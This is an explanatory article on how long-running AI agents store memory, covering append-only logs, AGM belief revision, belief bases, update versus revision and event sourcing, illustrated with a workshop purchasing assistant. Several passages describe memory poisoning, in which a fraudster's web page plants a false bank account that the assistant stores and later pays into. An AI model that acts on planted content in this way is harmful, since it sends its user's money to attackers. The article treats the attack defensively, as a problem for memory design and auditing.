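# Append-Only Memory and Belief Revision in Long-Running AI Agents

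## What does a long-running agent keep in memory, and what can go wrong with it?

A long-running AI agent acts over many sessions and carries stored information from one session to the next. Examples include a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks and a customer-support agent that handles a single case over many conversations. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, treats persistence as the defining property of such agents. What an agent stored last month can shape, or even authorize, what it does today, even if it hasn't been running continuously.

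Developers of such an agent have to decide what can happen to a memory entry after it is stored. In an append-only log, the agent or its software can add entries, but nobody can change or remove them. The alternative is overwriting, where new text replaces the old. An append-only log lets an overseer reconstruct what information the agent had at any past moment, such as when it made a bad purchase. However, false beliefs, personal data and planted entries stay in the log too. Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. The field is shared by philosophy, logic and computer science, and is decades older than today's agents.

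### Why the model needs a store outside itself

Most of these agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text from the text it is given. The context window is everything the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, compares it to working memory. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, tool definitions and the results of tools such as web search. In Anthropic's current models, it holds up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

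When a session ends, the model retains nothing of it. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that "remembers" that a user is vegetarian. Software outside the model saved the sentence "user is vegetarian" and adds it to each new conversation.

An agent still needs an outside store even if its window is big enough to hold months of messages, because putting them all back in each time works badly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the main reason. As the window holds more tokens, the model recalls any one item among them less accurately, an effect known as context rot. The model relates every token to every other, which makes n² relations for n tokens, and it has had less training on long texts because most of its training data is short. The documentation for the million-token models still includes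 a warning about context rot.

Developers use methods such as compaction and note-taking to select what an agent keeps. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full context window and starts a fresh one from the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes files outside the window and reads them back later. Claude used this method while playing a Pokémon game, keeping tallies over thousands of steps and continuing from its notes after each reset. With either method, the model usually chooses what to keep, and the choice comes before anyone can tell what will matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that reduces the risk from bad choices by keeping an append-only log of everything that happened in a session, separate from the context window. The software around the model can fetch any stretch of this log later.

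### The log, the store and the prompt

Take an assistant that buys parts for a workshop. In March its owner, Mara, types "Orlo ships from Lyon" about one of her suppliers, and the assistant stores the sentence verbatim. It then looks up the carrier's delivery times from Lyon and adds "Orlo parts arrive in two days". Because Mara likes to have her parts by Friday, it also adds "order from Orlo on Wednesdays".

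This assistant's raw log holds every message, document, tool call and tool result in the order they arrived. The store of extracted memories is much smaller and holds only the few sentences the assistant selected to keep. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, is smaller still. When Mara asks for bearings in April, the software searches the store and puts the entries it finds in the prompt with her request. The model then places the order on a Wednesday. Her remark about Lyon may not be in the prompt, so the model can act on a conclusion without having the grounds for it.

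Commercial products have versions of both the log and the store. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks, distinguishes a dedicated module for facts about the user from the recall of earlier conversations. The products it names include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Mistral's assistant. Memory is on by default in all of these except Mistral's.

Software can also compute the store from the log. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent whose records are append-only files. In normal operation nothing modifies or deletes a record, and the software works out the agent's present state by replaying the records in order. Software engineers call this general technique event sourcing. The result is the current view, meaning what the agent is shown as holding now. A sentence may drop out of the current view even though it stays in the log permanently.

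*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, writes the cycle of reading and writing as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t),\, g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as Mara's request for bearings. The function $R$ reads the relevant part of the memory $M_t$, and the model with its instructions, $\pi$, turns the input, the retrieved memories and the current goals $g_t$ into an action $a_t$. The function $U$ then produces the next memory state from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. What the agent writes to memory affects its later decisions, and those decisions affect what it writes next, so one bad entry can corrupt the memory for many steps.

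In the survey's account, $U$ not only appends but also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. A designer can choose whether $U$ overwrites or appends separately for the log and for the store.

### Source memories and derived memories

Source memories are inputs the agent received, such as Mara's sentence about Lyon, documents, and tool results like the carrier's delivery times. Derived memories are ones the agent wrote from other memories, such as "Orlo parts arrive in two days" and "Order from Orlo on Wednesdays." A provenance graph records which memories each derived memory came from. Here it would link the Wednesday rule to the two-day estimate and Mara's wish about Fridays, and the estimate to her sentence about Lyon and the carrier's delivery times.

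*From Storage to Experience* (2026) similarly distinguishes whole interaction histories from the refined entries that an agent writes after reflecting on them. The refined entries are shorter and easier to use, but the agent can get them wrong even when every source is true.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 unedited memories that two memory-writing systems had produced from two collections of long conversations. When they compared each memory with only the passages that the system had cited for it, 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other lacked sufficient support. When they added up to twelve further passages from the earlier conversation, about 60% of these memories turned out to be supported, which left between 17% and 21% of all the memories unsupported. The search could have missed some evidence, and the labels came mostly from models,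 though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. Even so, roughly one inadequately supported entry in five is a lot for a store that is used as fact in later tasks.

These failures can look harmless. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive circle of friends. The stored memory said that she was building the academy and that her friends were supporting the project. Both additions are plausible, but the conversation doesn't establish either of them.

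Rewriting memories adds more errors. Liu and Zhao had models consolidate their memories repeatedly and measured the share of memories in which an event's time or status had changed, for instance from planned to done. With Gemma, the share with altered times rose from 8.4% at first writing to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share with altered status rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both shares ended above 90%. The set of records also varied between rounds, so the figures do not isolate the effect of rewriting. Still, rewriting could turn "Orlo may move to Gdansk" into "Orlo moved to Gdansk" with no new information.

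Deleting a correct memory can do as much damage as keeping a bad one, so an agent should be cautious about deleting whatever looks doubtful. In the same study, when the researchers swapped a correct memory for a distorted one, the rate of wrong answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. When they removed the correct memory, on questions that needed it, the rate rose by 93 to 99.5 points. They designed these tests so that the memory mattered, and ordinary use would show smaller effects.

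### What overwriting does to the record

The advantage of overwriting is that the agent stops seeing the old text. A stale memory is an entry that is no longer true but that the agent can still retrieve, and such memories cause everyday errors. Bronsdon, whose newsletter is sponsored by a company that sells agent memory, reports that his agent told him a vendor approval was still pending a week after he had cleared it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites ChatGPT's memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Without it, ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore to a user who has flown home.

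An agent can clean up its memory without destroying the old store. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature for developers, the model reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. The original store is unchanged, so a reviewer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds a log of changes that shows which agent and session a memory came from. Developers can restore an earlier version and can also redact content from the history, so the log is not strictly append-only.

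The old versions matter to auditors, meaning anyone who later has to explain what the agent did, such as Mara, her accountant or a regulator. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) says an auditor should be able to find out, for any response, what the system retrieved, by which query, with what weighting and why. If the stored sentences have since changed, nobody can tell from the store what the system retrieved. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) counts auditing past decisions among the purposes of persistent memory, but also lists unregulated growth and missing revision among its recurring failures. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), letting memory accumulate without constraint adds noise, creates privacy risk and makes retrieval worse.

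### Four kinds of trouble in Mara's store

Suppose Orlo moves to Gdansk on June 1 and Mara mentions it on June 10. "Orlo ships from Lyon" was true when the assistant stored it but is now false. The assistant should supersede the entry, marking it as replaced but keeping its text. The old entry shows that the April and May orders were sensible. An order on June 5 was based on the wrong location, but it was reasonable given what the assistant had been told. If "Gdansk" overwrites "Lyon", the assistant seems to have allowed two days for parts from Gdansk, and an auditor can't tell when Orlo moved or when the assistant learned of it. Either way, the two-day estimate is still in the store, and its wording doesn't mention Lyon.

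Suppose instead that Orlo was never in Lyon and Mara had confused it with another supplier. The entry was false from the first day, so the assistant should retract it. Retracting a belief means no longer holding it, without adopting its opposite. Mara has told the assistant that the Lyon entry is false, but not that the conclusions drawn from it are. The assistant no longer has a reason to believe that Orlo parts arrive in two days, but it has no reason to believe that they don't. Theorists of belief change distinguish this case, where the old belief was wrong, from the move to Gdansk, where the world changed. Overwriting the entry hides the difference. If Mara adds that Orlo has always shipped from Gdansk, the overwritten entry is the same as it would be after a move, and an auditor can no longer tell whether the spring orders were based on a fact or a mistake.

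The third problem is that the assistant may have to erase an entry that is correct. A driver who delivers Orlo's parts once put his phone number in a delivery notice, and the assistant stored it and wrote a note to call that number when the gate is shut. The driver asks Mara to erase it. Superseding or retracting the number would not meet his request, since both leave it readable in the log. Erasing content means making it unrecoverable, along with its copies and backups. Overwriting one entry in the store is not enough, because the number remains in the delivery notice, in the note about the gate, and perhaps in a summary of the week. Ding and colleagues find that existing methods of forgetting have this flaw, since they alter one representation of a record but leave derived copies in place. Overwriting also leaves the auditor with too little evidence. She should not be able to read the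 number after the erasure, but she may well need to confirm that somebody carried it out, and when.

Finally, the assistant compares prices on the web and stores a new bank account for Orlo from a page it reads. The account belongs to a fraudster. This is memory poisoning, which means getting an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. As Ding and colleagues point out, a planted entry can take effect long after the session in which it arrived. Retracting the account would stop the next payment, but by then the assistant may have written itself a rule to pay all of Orlo's invoices there, and may have paid two of them. It may also have taken a price list from the same page, which can no longer be trusted either. Mara needs to remove the entry and all its effects, but changing the assistant's memory can't reverse payments already made. If the assistant overwrites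 the false account with the right one, its memory will look correct, but an auditor will no longer be able to find out which page the false account came from, what else the assistant took from that page or which payments relied on it.

Researchers have worked far more on filling memories than on repairing them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, while 66 deal with forgetting and only 27 offer any way to roll back what a bad record caused. Even the count of 27 somewhat overstates progress, because it includes both restoring a stored fact, which is fairly easy, and reversing an action in the outside world, which may be impossible. The survey also notes a conflict that Mara's last two troubles illustrate. Tracing the fraud requires a permanent record of what the assistant read and what it wrote from it, but if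 that record also covers the delivery notice, it keeps the driver's phone number.

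## What makes a change of belief rational?

When Mara corrects one entry, her assistant has to work out what else to stop believing. The standard theory of how to do this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its guiding idea is that a reasoner should accept new information while giving up as little as possible of what it already believes. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from the logic of "if ... then" sentences. *On the logic of theory change* (1985), which the three wrote together, is still the starting point for the field.

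### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set $K$, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. In symbols, $K = Cn(K)$, where $Cn(K)$ is the set of all logical consequences of $K$. An agent that believes "Orlo ships from Lyon" therefore also believes "Orlo ships from Lyon or from Lisbon", along with infinitely many other sentences of no interest. No real agent works all of these out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer, which is that a belief set holds what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed.

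In expansion, the agent adds a sentence $p$ and removes nothing:

$$K + p = Cn(K \cup \{p\})$$

In contraction, written $K \div p$, the agent stops believing $p$. It adds nothing and removes enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest. Retracting an entry is a contraction. In revision, written $K * p$, the agent adds $p$ and removes whatever contradicts it.

Expansion goes badly wrong when the new sentence conflicts with the old ones, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that added "Orlo does not ship from Lyon" to "Orlo ships from Lyon" would be committed to every sentence in its language. The Levi identity avoids this by building revision out of the other two operations, with $\neg p$ standing for "not $p$":

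$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that Orlo does not ship from Lyon, the assistant first stops believing that it does, which leaves it with no opinion on whether Orlo ships from there, and then adds the new belief. If Mara says only that her remark about Lyon was unfounded, the assistant should take only the first step. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, examining what they still believe after someone withdraws the evidence in their prompt.

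### The eight postulates

AGM's postulates are conditions that any rational revision should meet, however the agent carries it out. In the table, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\subseteq$ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set.

| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K * p = Cn(K * p)$ | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | $p \in K * p$ | The agent believes the new information. |
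| Inclusion | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ | The agent adds only the new information and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ | If the new information does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K * p$ | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if the new information is itself one. |
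| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, $K * p = K * q$ | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | $K * (p \wedge q) \subseteq (K * p) + q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together gives the agent no belief that it would lack after revising by $p$ and then simply adding $q$. |
| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K * p$, then $(K * p) + q \subseteq K * (p \wedge q)$ | If $q$ is compatible with the result of revising by $p$, learning both together gives the agent everything that the two steps would. |

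Suppose Mara has two pieces of news about Orlo, and the second doesn't contradict what the assistant believes after hearing the first. Together, Superexpansion and Subexpansion mean that the assistant should end up with the same beliefs whether she sends the news in one message or two.

Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that the postulates describe rational revision, so a person who breaks one in real life doesn't refute the theory. A better test is whether breaking a postulate is ever reasonable, and breaking Success sometimes is. The postulates also allow more than one outcome for the same revision.

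### Two beliefs and a surprise

Let $p$ be "Orlo ships from Lyon" and $q$ be "Orlo's parts arrive in two days". The assistant believes $p$ and also $p \rightarrow q$, which it got from the carrier. Together they imply $q$. Mara now says that the parts do not arrive in two days ($\neg q$). By the Levi identity, the assistant should contract by $q$ and then add $\neg q$.

Start with just the two sentences the assistant was given. They have four subsets. The full pair $\{p,\, p \rightarrow q\}$ implies $q$, so it cannot stay. The sets $\{p\}$, $\{p \rightarrow q\}$ and the empty set do not imply $q$, but the empty set gives up more than necessary. That leaves two maximal subsets, which logicians call remainders:

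$$\{p,\; p \rightarrow q\} \perp q \;=\; \{\, \{p\},\; \{p \rightarrow q\} \,\}$$

If the assistant keeps $p$ and adds $\neg q$, it believes that Orlo ships from Lyon and that the carrier's delivery times are wrong. If it keeps $p \rightarrow q$ instead, it has to conclude that Orlo does not ship from Lyon. Both results are consistent and include Mara's news, and each requires the assistant to give up one of its two sentences. Logic cannot settle which is better, because the answer depends on whether Mara or the carrier is the more reliable source, and the sentences don't include that information.

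The full belief set produces the same tie. If $p$ and $q$ are the only basic sentences in the language, its remainders are $Cn(\{p\})$ and $Cn(\{p \leftrightarrow q\})$, where $p \leftrightarrow q$ means that $p$ and $q$ are both true or both false. The second remainder is slightly stronger than $p \rightarrow q$ alone because it also includes $q \rightarrow p$, which is in the belief set because it follows from $p$. The assistant can keep both conditionals without being able to derive $q$.

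The 1985 paper's main innovation was partial meet contraction, which uses a selection function $\gamma$ to pick the best remainders. The agent then keeps only what all of those have in common:

$$K \div q = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp q)$$

The paper proved that the operations built this way are exactly those that satisfy Gärdenfors's six basic postulates for contraction. But the postulates don't rule out a poor selection function. If the function always picks a single remainder, every revision that contradicts an old belief leaves the agent with an opinion on every question its language can express, including ones it has never considered. If it always picks all the remainders, the agent loses nearly all its old beliefs. In the example, the two remainders share only the consequences of $q \rightarrow p$, which already follows from $\neg q$, so the assistant ends up believing only $\neg q$ and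 its consequences.

With a larger store, an assistant that learned of one late delivery would likewise forget the names of all its suppliers and still satisfy all eight postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that AGM does not protect against losing unrelated information, and that researchers have had to propose further postulates to do so. The postulates are a useful check on a memory system, but a system that satisfies them can still be useless.

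### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank their beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is how useful the beliefs are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the less entrenched belief when they have to drop one. For example, a law of nature explains far more than a single observation does, so the agent should usually keep the law.

Write $a \le b$ for "$a$ is at most as entrenched as $b$" and $a < b$ for "$a$ is less entrenched than $b$". The ordering has to be transitive, and it has to satisfy some further conditions. Under Dominance, if $a$ implies $b$ then $a \le b$, because an agent cannot give up $b$ and keep $a$. Under Conjunctiveness, "$a$ and $b$" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts, since an agent that gives up the conjunction must give up $a$ or $b$. When the agent contracts by $q$, where $q$ is not a logical truth, it keeps a belief $r$ exactly when

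$$q < (q \vee r)$$

with $\vee$ meaning "or". In Mara's case, the assistant keeps $p$ if $q$ is less entrenched than $p \vee q$. It keeps $p \rightarrow q$ if $q$ is less entrenched than $q \vee (p \rightarrow q)$, which is equivalent to $p \rightarrow q$ itself. Now $q$ is equivalent to the conjunction of $p \vee q$ and $p \rightarrow q$. By Conjunctiveness it is at least as entrenched as one of them, so the assistant has to drop at least one of its two beliefs.

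The outcome therefore depends on whether $p \vee q$ or $p \rightarrow q$ is more entrenched. Here $p \vee q$ amounts to "if the parts don't take two days, Orlo still ships from Lyon", and $p \rightarrow q$ amounts to "if the parts don't take two days, Orlo doesn't ship from Lyon". The assistant keeps its belief about Lyon if $p \vee q$ is more entrenched, and the carrier's rule if $p \rightarrow q$ is. If they tie, it gives up both the belief and the rule.

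This settles the example once somebody supplies an ordering. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that the theory offers limited guidance on how to get such preferences from users, data or experts. An assistant could rank Mara's remarks above web pages, or a carrier's published table above Mara's recollection, and either ranking would be consistent with AGM.

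Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, first presented in 1996, that two agents can hold the same beliefs with different strengths, and so can react differently to the same news while both being rational. To judge how Mara's assistant reacted on June 10, an auditor therefore needs to know both what it believed on June 9 and how it ranked those beliefs.

The postulates also imply that learning something the agent already believes changes nothing, a result Friedman and Halpern question. If the carrier confirms what Mara said about Lyon, the assistant has good reason to hold the belief more firmly, and that could determine which beliefs it gives up in the next revision. The belief set is the same before and after the confirmation, but a log would contain both reports. Researchers on iterated revision study how the ordering should change from one revision to the next.

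### Beliefs that stand on their own

No program can store an infinite belief set, and Almeida and Casals note that even finite versions of AGM revision are intractable in the worst case. The logician Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore developed the theory for belief bases, which are finite sets of statements that an agent explicitly holds. Everything else the agent believes follows from these statements and lasts only as long as they support it. An agent's store of memories is much closer to a belief base than to a belief set.

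Two belief bases can imply the same things and still lead to different beliefs after a retraction. Suppose one assistant has stored $\{p, q\}$, where $p$ is "Orlo ships from Lyon" and $q$ is "Orlo's parts arrive in two days". Another has stored $\{p,\, p \rightarrow q\}$, where $p \rightarrow q$ is the carrier's rule that if Orlo ships from Lyon, its parts arrive in two days. The two assistants believe the same things until Mara retracts the remark about Lyon and both remove $p$. The first still believes that the parts arrive in two days, because it stored $q$ as a separate fact. The second correctly has no opinion on delivery times, because it no longer has any basis for $q$.

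Mara's assistant made the worse choice when it wrote "Orlo parts arrive in two days" as a separate entry. In the theory's terms, it promoted a conclusion to a basic belief. Truth maintenance systems, which are older than AGM, deal with this problem by recording the reasons for each belief.

A belief base can also hold a contradiction for a while. The only inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches it loses all trace of what it believed before. An inconsistent base is still a list of particular entries, so the agent can add the new entry first and remove the conflict afterwards. Hansson calls this external revision. It suits an append-only log because the software can resolve conflicts later, in the current view.

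An agent should remove no more than it has to. Hansson's Relevance postulate makes this precise. If an agent with base $A$ contracts by $p$ and drops an entry $r$, there must be some set $A'$, with $A \div p \subseteq A' \subseteq A$, that does not imply $p$ but would if $r$ were added. Core-retainment is weaker. It also requires a subset of $A$ that implies $p$ only when $r$ is added, but that subset need not include everything the agent has kept.

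Suppose the store holds "Orlo ships from Lyon, France", "Orlo ships from France" and "parts from France arrive in two days", and the assistant has to stop believing that Orlo's parts arrive in two days. Dropping the entry about French parts is enough. An assistant that also drops the Lyon entry satisfies Core-retainment, because that entry and the one about French parts together imply a two-day delivery. But it violates Relevance. "Orlo ships from France" is still in the store, so the unwanted conclusion depends only on the missing entry about French parts, and keeping the Lyon entry would not have restored it. Relevance is the better rule for a memory system because it rules out such needless removals.

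### Recovery

For belief sets, the postulate that guards against needless loss is Recovery, the most disputed in the theory:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

If an agent gives up $p$ and later adds it again, it should get back everything it believed before giving up $p$. That seems right for someone who believes she has a dollar in her pocket, comes to doubt it and then finds the dollar.

The standard counterexample to Recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells him that Cleopatra did have a child. He should now believe only that she had a child, since his only evidence for a son and a daughter was the novel. But Recovery requires him to believe again that she had both.

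The cause is logical closure. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son ($s$) is also committed to "if Cleopatra had a child ($c$), she had a son", because a conditional follows from its second half. By Peirce's law, $c$ follows from $(c \rightarrow s) \rightarrow c$, so adding this conditional to a set that doesn't imply $c$ can never produce a set that does. Every remainder therefore contains the conditional, which survives the contraction and restores the belief that she had a son when the belief that she had a child is added back.

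This doesn't happen in a belief base. The reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". Each implies that she had a child, so he has to remove both. The odd conditional was never an entry, so it isn't left behind. When he adds "Cleopatra had a child", he gets that sentence and its consequences.

Obeying Recovery could cost money if an agent's memory contains planted entries. Suppose an assistant reads a number for Orlo's "new bank account" on a fraudster's page, then learns that the page is fake and stops believing that Orlo has a new account. Orlo later writes that it has changed banks but doesn't give the account details. An assistant that obeyed Recovery would at once believe the fraudster's number again.

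Sometimes all the removed beliefs should come back. If the reader's friend had confused two books, and the one about Cleopatra was a serious history after all, the reader should again believe that she had a son and a daughter. The operations $\div$ and $+$ can't distinguish this case from the other, since in both the reader removes a sentence and then adds it. Software can tell them apart if the log records why the agent removed each entry. It can restore the old entries if that reason was mistaken. If the agent instead learns the fact from another source, it should add only what that source supports.

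Nobody has yet found a good substitute for Recovery in belief sets. Any contraction on a belief set that satisfies Core-retainment, a seemingly weaker condition, also satisfies Recovery. Severe withdrawal doesn't satisfy Recovery, but it has a strange consequence. Given any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Either giving up the belief about her car would make her lose the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse would be true. Recovery seems to be a by-product of logical closure, so designers of agent memory don't need to aim for it.

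### The record was wrong, or the world changed

So far, the new information has been about a world that stays the same. Orlo's move to Gdansk on June 1 is different because "Orlo ships from Lyon" was true when the assistant stored it. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) use "revision" only for new information about a static world. When the world changes, the agent should perform an "update", and they argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updates.

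Revision and update can give different results even when the sentence is the same. Suppose Orlo has warehouses in Lyon and Gdansk, and the assistant knows that exactly one is open but not which. If Mara reports that the open one is Gdansk, the assistant should revise its beliefs and conclude that Lyon is closed. If she reports instead that Orlo has just opened Gdansk, the assistant should update its beliefs without concluding anything about Lyon, which may have been open all along.

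*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) explains how this happens. In an update, the agent takes each situation it considers possible and asks how that situation would most plausibly have developed. If only Lyon was open, both warehouses are open now. If only Gdansk was open, nothing has changed. Both outcomes remain possible, so the agent doesn't know whether Lyon is closed. In a revision, the agent uses the news to rule out the possibility that only Lyon was open. The update breaks Vacuity because the agent lost its belief that only one warehouse was open, even though "Gdansk is open" didn't contradict anything it believed.

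Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each sentence. A revision then adds a sentence about the earlier time, and an update adds one about the later time. "Orlo shipped from Lyon in March" and "Orlo ships from Gdansk from June 1" don't contradict each other, so the assistant can keep both permanently. Friedman and Halpern make a similar point in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, where they say that revision depends on sentences keeping their truth value, even if the world changes. If the entries in an append-only log are dated, a change in the world never makes an old entry false. To use the entries, however, the assistant must also assume that things stay as they were until it hears otherwise, and that assumption can go stale.

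An agent can't always tell whether the world has changed or its earlier belief was wrong. In an example from *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, a reasoner believes that a bird, Tweety, has a broken wing. If it then learns that the wing isn't broken, the wing may have healed or may never have been broken. The formal theories of update, which handles changes in the world, and revision, which corrects mistaken beliefs, are also similar. Bonanno (2023), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, represents both with a single class of models and reduces the difference to two properties, which revision has in a stronger form.

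A delivery note marked "Gdansk" shows Mara's assistant only where the parts came from that day. Orlo may have moved, or it may never have been in Lyon. The assistant can safely stop relying on Lyon for its next order, but it should ask Mara which of the two happened and leave the question open in the record until she answers.

### Refusing new information

Success is the most controversial of the basic revision postulates. An agent that obeys it believes whatever it has just been told. If a web page gives a new bank account for Orlo, the assistant believes the page and drops the correct account. Almeida and Casals describe this as full deference to new inputs. They add that an input loses its priority once accepted, so the next message can overturn it just as easily.

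Friedman and Halpern give the example of a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She climbs the tower of Pisa, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel, and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, but she might after several. In one model that Friedman and Halpern describe, the agent weighs a conflicting observation against its existing beliefs. In another, the agent's sensors are reliable, so it knows and always believes whatever it observes.

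In non-prioritized revision, the agent may refuse an input. The simplest version is credibility-limited revision, in which the agent revises as usual if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences and otherwise changes nothing. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes this as sacrificing Success for Consistency. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a core of beliefs and refuses any input that contradicts them. Mara could put her suppliers' bank account details in this core.

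An agent can also accept part of an input. In selective revision it replaces the sentence $p$ by a weaker sentence $f(p)$ and revises by that:

$$K \circ p = K * f(p)$$

If an email states that Orlo closes for August and has a new bank account, the assistant could accept the closing dates and leave the account for Mara to check. Aravanis and Koutras extend this idea of partial acceptance to updates. In their example, a robot is told to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup is broken, so the robot can move it but not fill it. Under a standard update, the robot would believe that it had filled the broken cup, and under one earlier alternative it would reject the whole instruction and leave the cup where it was. Their operator lets the robot accept only the part that is possible.

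Rejecting new information also has risks. Orlo might really change banks, and an assistant that rejects the news will keep paying into a closed account. And if a false belief gets into the protected core, nobody, not even Mara, can correct it by telling the assistant the truth. The theory describes how an agent should behave once it has decided which inputs are credible, but it leaves that decision to the designer.

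*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests Nous, a memory system that weighs new observations by probability instead of always accepting the latest one. On three conversations from LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, the weighing made no difference, because those conversations rarely contain unreliable statements that contradict earlier ones. On a test built around contradictions and outdated facts, it had a large advantage once the system also used the wording of each observation, such as how sure the speaker sounded, to estimate its reliability. That should help with a user who says "I think Orlo moved", but a fraudster could get a high reliability estimate by sounding sure.

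Friedman and Halpern set out a defence of the success postulate. Gärdenfors meant the postulates to apply only to information that the agent has already decided to accept, so the agent screens information before revision starts. They also distinguish what a sensor reads from what is the case, so the agent can take the reading as certain and still doubt what it indicates. AGM itself does not represent such readings. As Camargo notes, the revised belief set contains $p$ and its consequences but not the statement that somebody informed the agent that $p$.

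An append-only log can store that missing statement. "A web page gave this account number for Orlo" is true even though the number belongs to a fraudster, and it remains true after Mara discovers the fraud. The assistant can therefore log every report and apply its standards of credibility only to the current view, where it decides which reported facts to believe.

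## How does an append-only log work, and what can an overseer check with it?

If the log keeps every report and the current view keeps only what the agent believes, a program has to compute the view from the log. This technique is called event sourcing, and it is much older than language-model agents. Fowler (2005) explains it in *Event Sourcing* using a program that tracks ships. An ordinary tracking program stores each ship's current port and overwrites it when the ship moves. An event-sourced program also stores every movement as an event, such as "King Roy departs San Francisco", and changes a ship's position only through these events.

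That restriction separates event sourcing from ordinary logging. Many programs change their data directly and write a log on the side, so the log and the data can stop matching. If every change goes through an event, a developer can discard the data and rebuild them from the events. The developer can also recover any past state by stopping the rebuild early, or replay the history with a wrong event corrected.

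Young (2021), in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*, compares an append-only log to a bank account, where the balance is the sum of all past transactions. If a customer thinks she has $207 and the bank thinks she has $103, they can go through the transactions together. If the bank stored only the balance, it could not show how it arrived at $103.

Programmers call this kind of computation a fold. It starts from an empty state $s_0$ and applies one function $f$ to each event $e_i$ in order:

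$$s_i = f(s_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

After $n$ events, $s_n$ is the current view. The events are fixed, but the designer chooses $f$ and has to settle in it everything that the theory of belief revision leaves open, such as whether a statement from Mara takes priority over a web page.

### Mara's log, entry by entry

Suppose Mara's log for the spring has six entries. In the last one, which is new, she realises on June 20 that she was wrong about Lyon from the start.

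| No. | Recorded | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3 | Mara: "Orlo ships from Lyon." |
| 2 | March 3 | Carrier's website: parcels from Lyon take two days. |
| 3 | March 3 | Assistant, from entries 1 and 2: "Orlo parts arrive in two days." |
| 4 | June 5 | Assistant, using entry 3: ordered bearings from Orlo. |
| 5 | June 10 | Mara: "Orlo moved to Gdansk on June 1." |
| 6 | June 20 | Mara: "Orlo was never in Lyon. It shipped from Porto until the move." |

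Let $f$ follow two rules. A statement about Orlo's location replaces whatever the view contains for the same dates. Anything else simply goes into the view. After entry 3, the view contains Lyon, the carrier's delivery time and the two-day estimate. Entry 4 adds the order. Entry 5 splits the location into Lyon until the end of May and Gdansk from June 1, and entry 6 replaces Lyon with Porto. The current view is then:

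- Orlo has shipped from Gdansk since June 1, and shipped from Porto before that.
- Parcels from Lyon take two days.
- Orlo parts arrive in two days.
- The assistant ordered bearings on June 5.

The third line no longer has any basis, but it is still there because $f$ has no rule for conclusions. The fault is easy to find, since entry 3 lists entry 1 as a source. Event sourcing doesn't fix it, so either the designer has to give $f$ a better rule or the assistant has to append an entry that withdraws entry 3.

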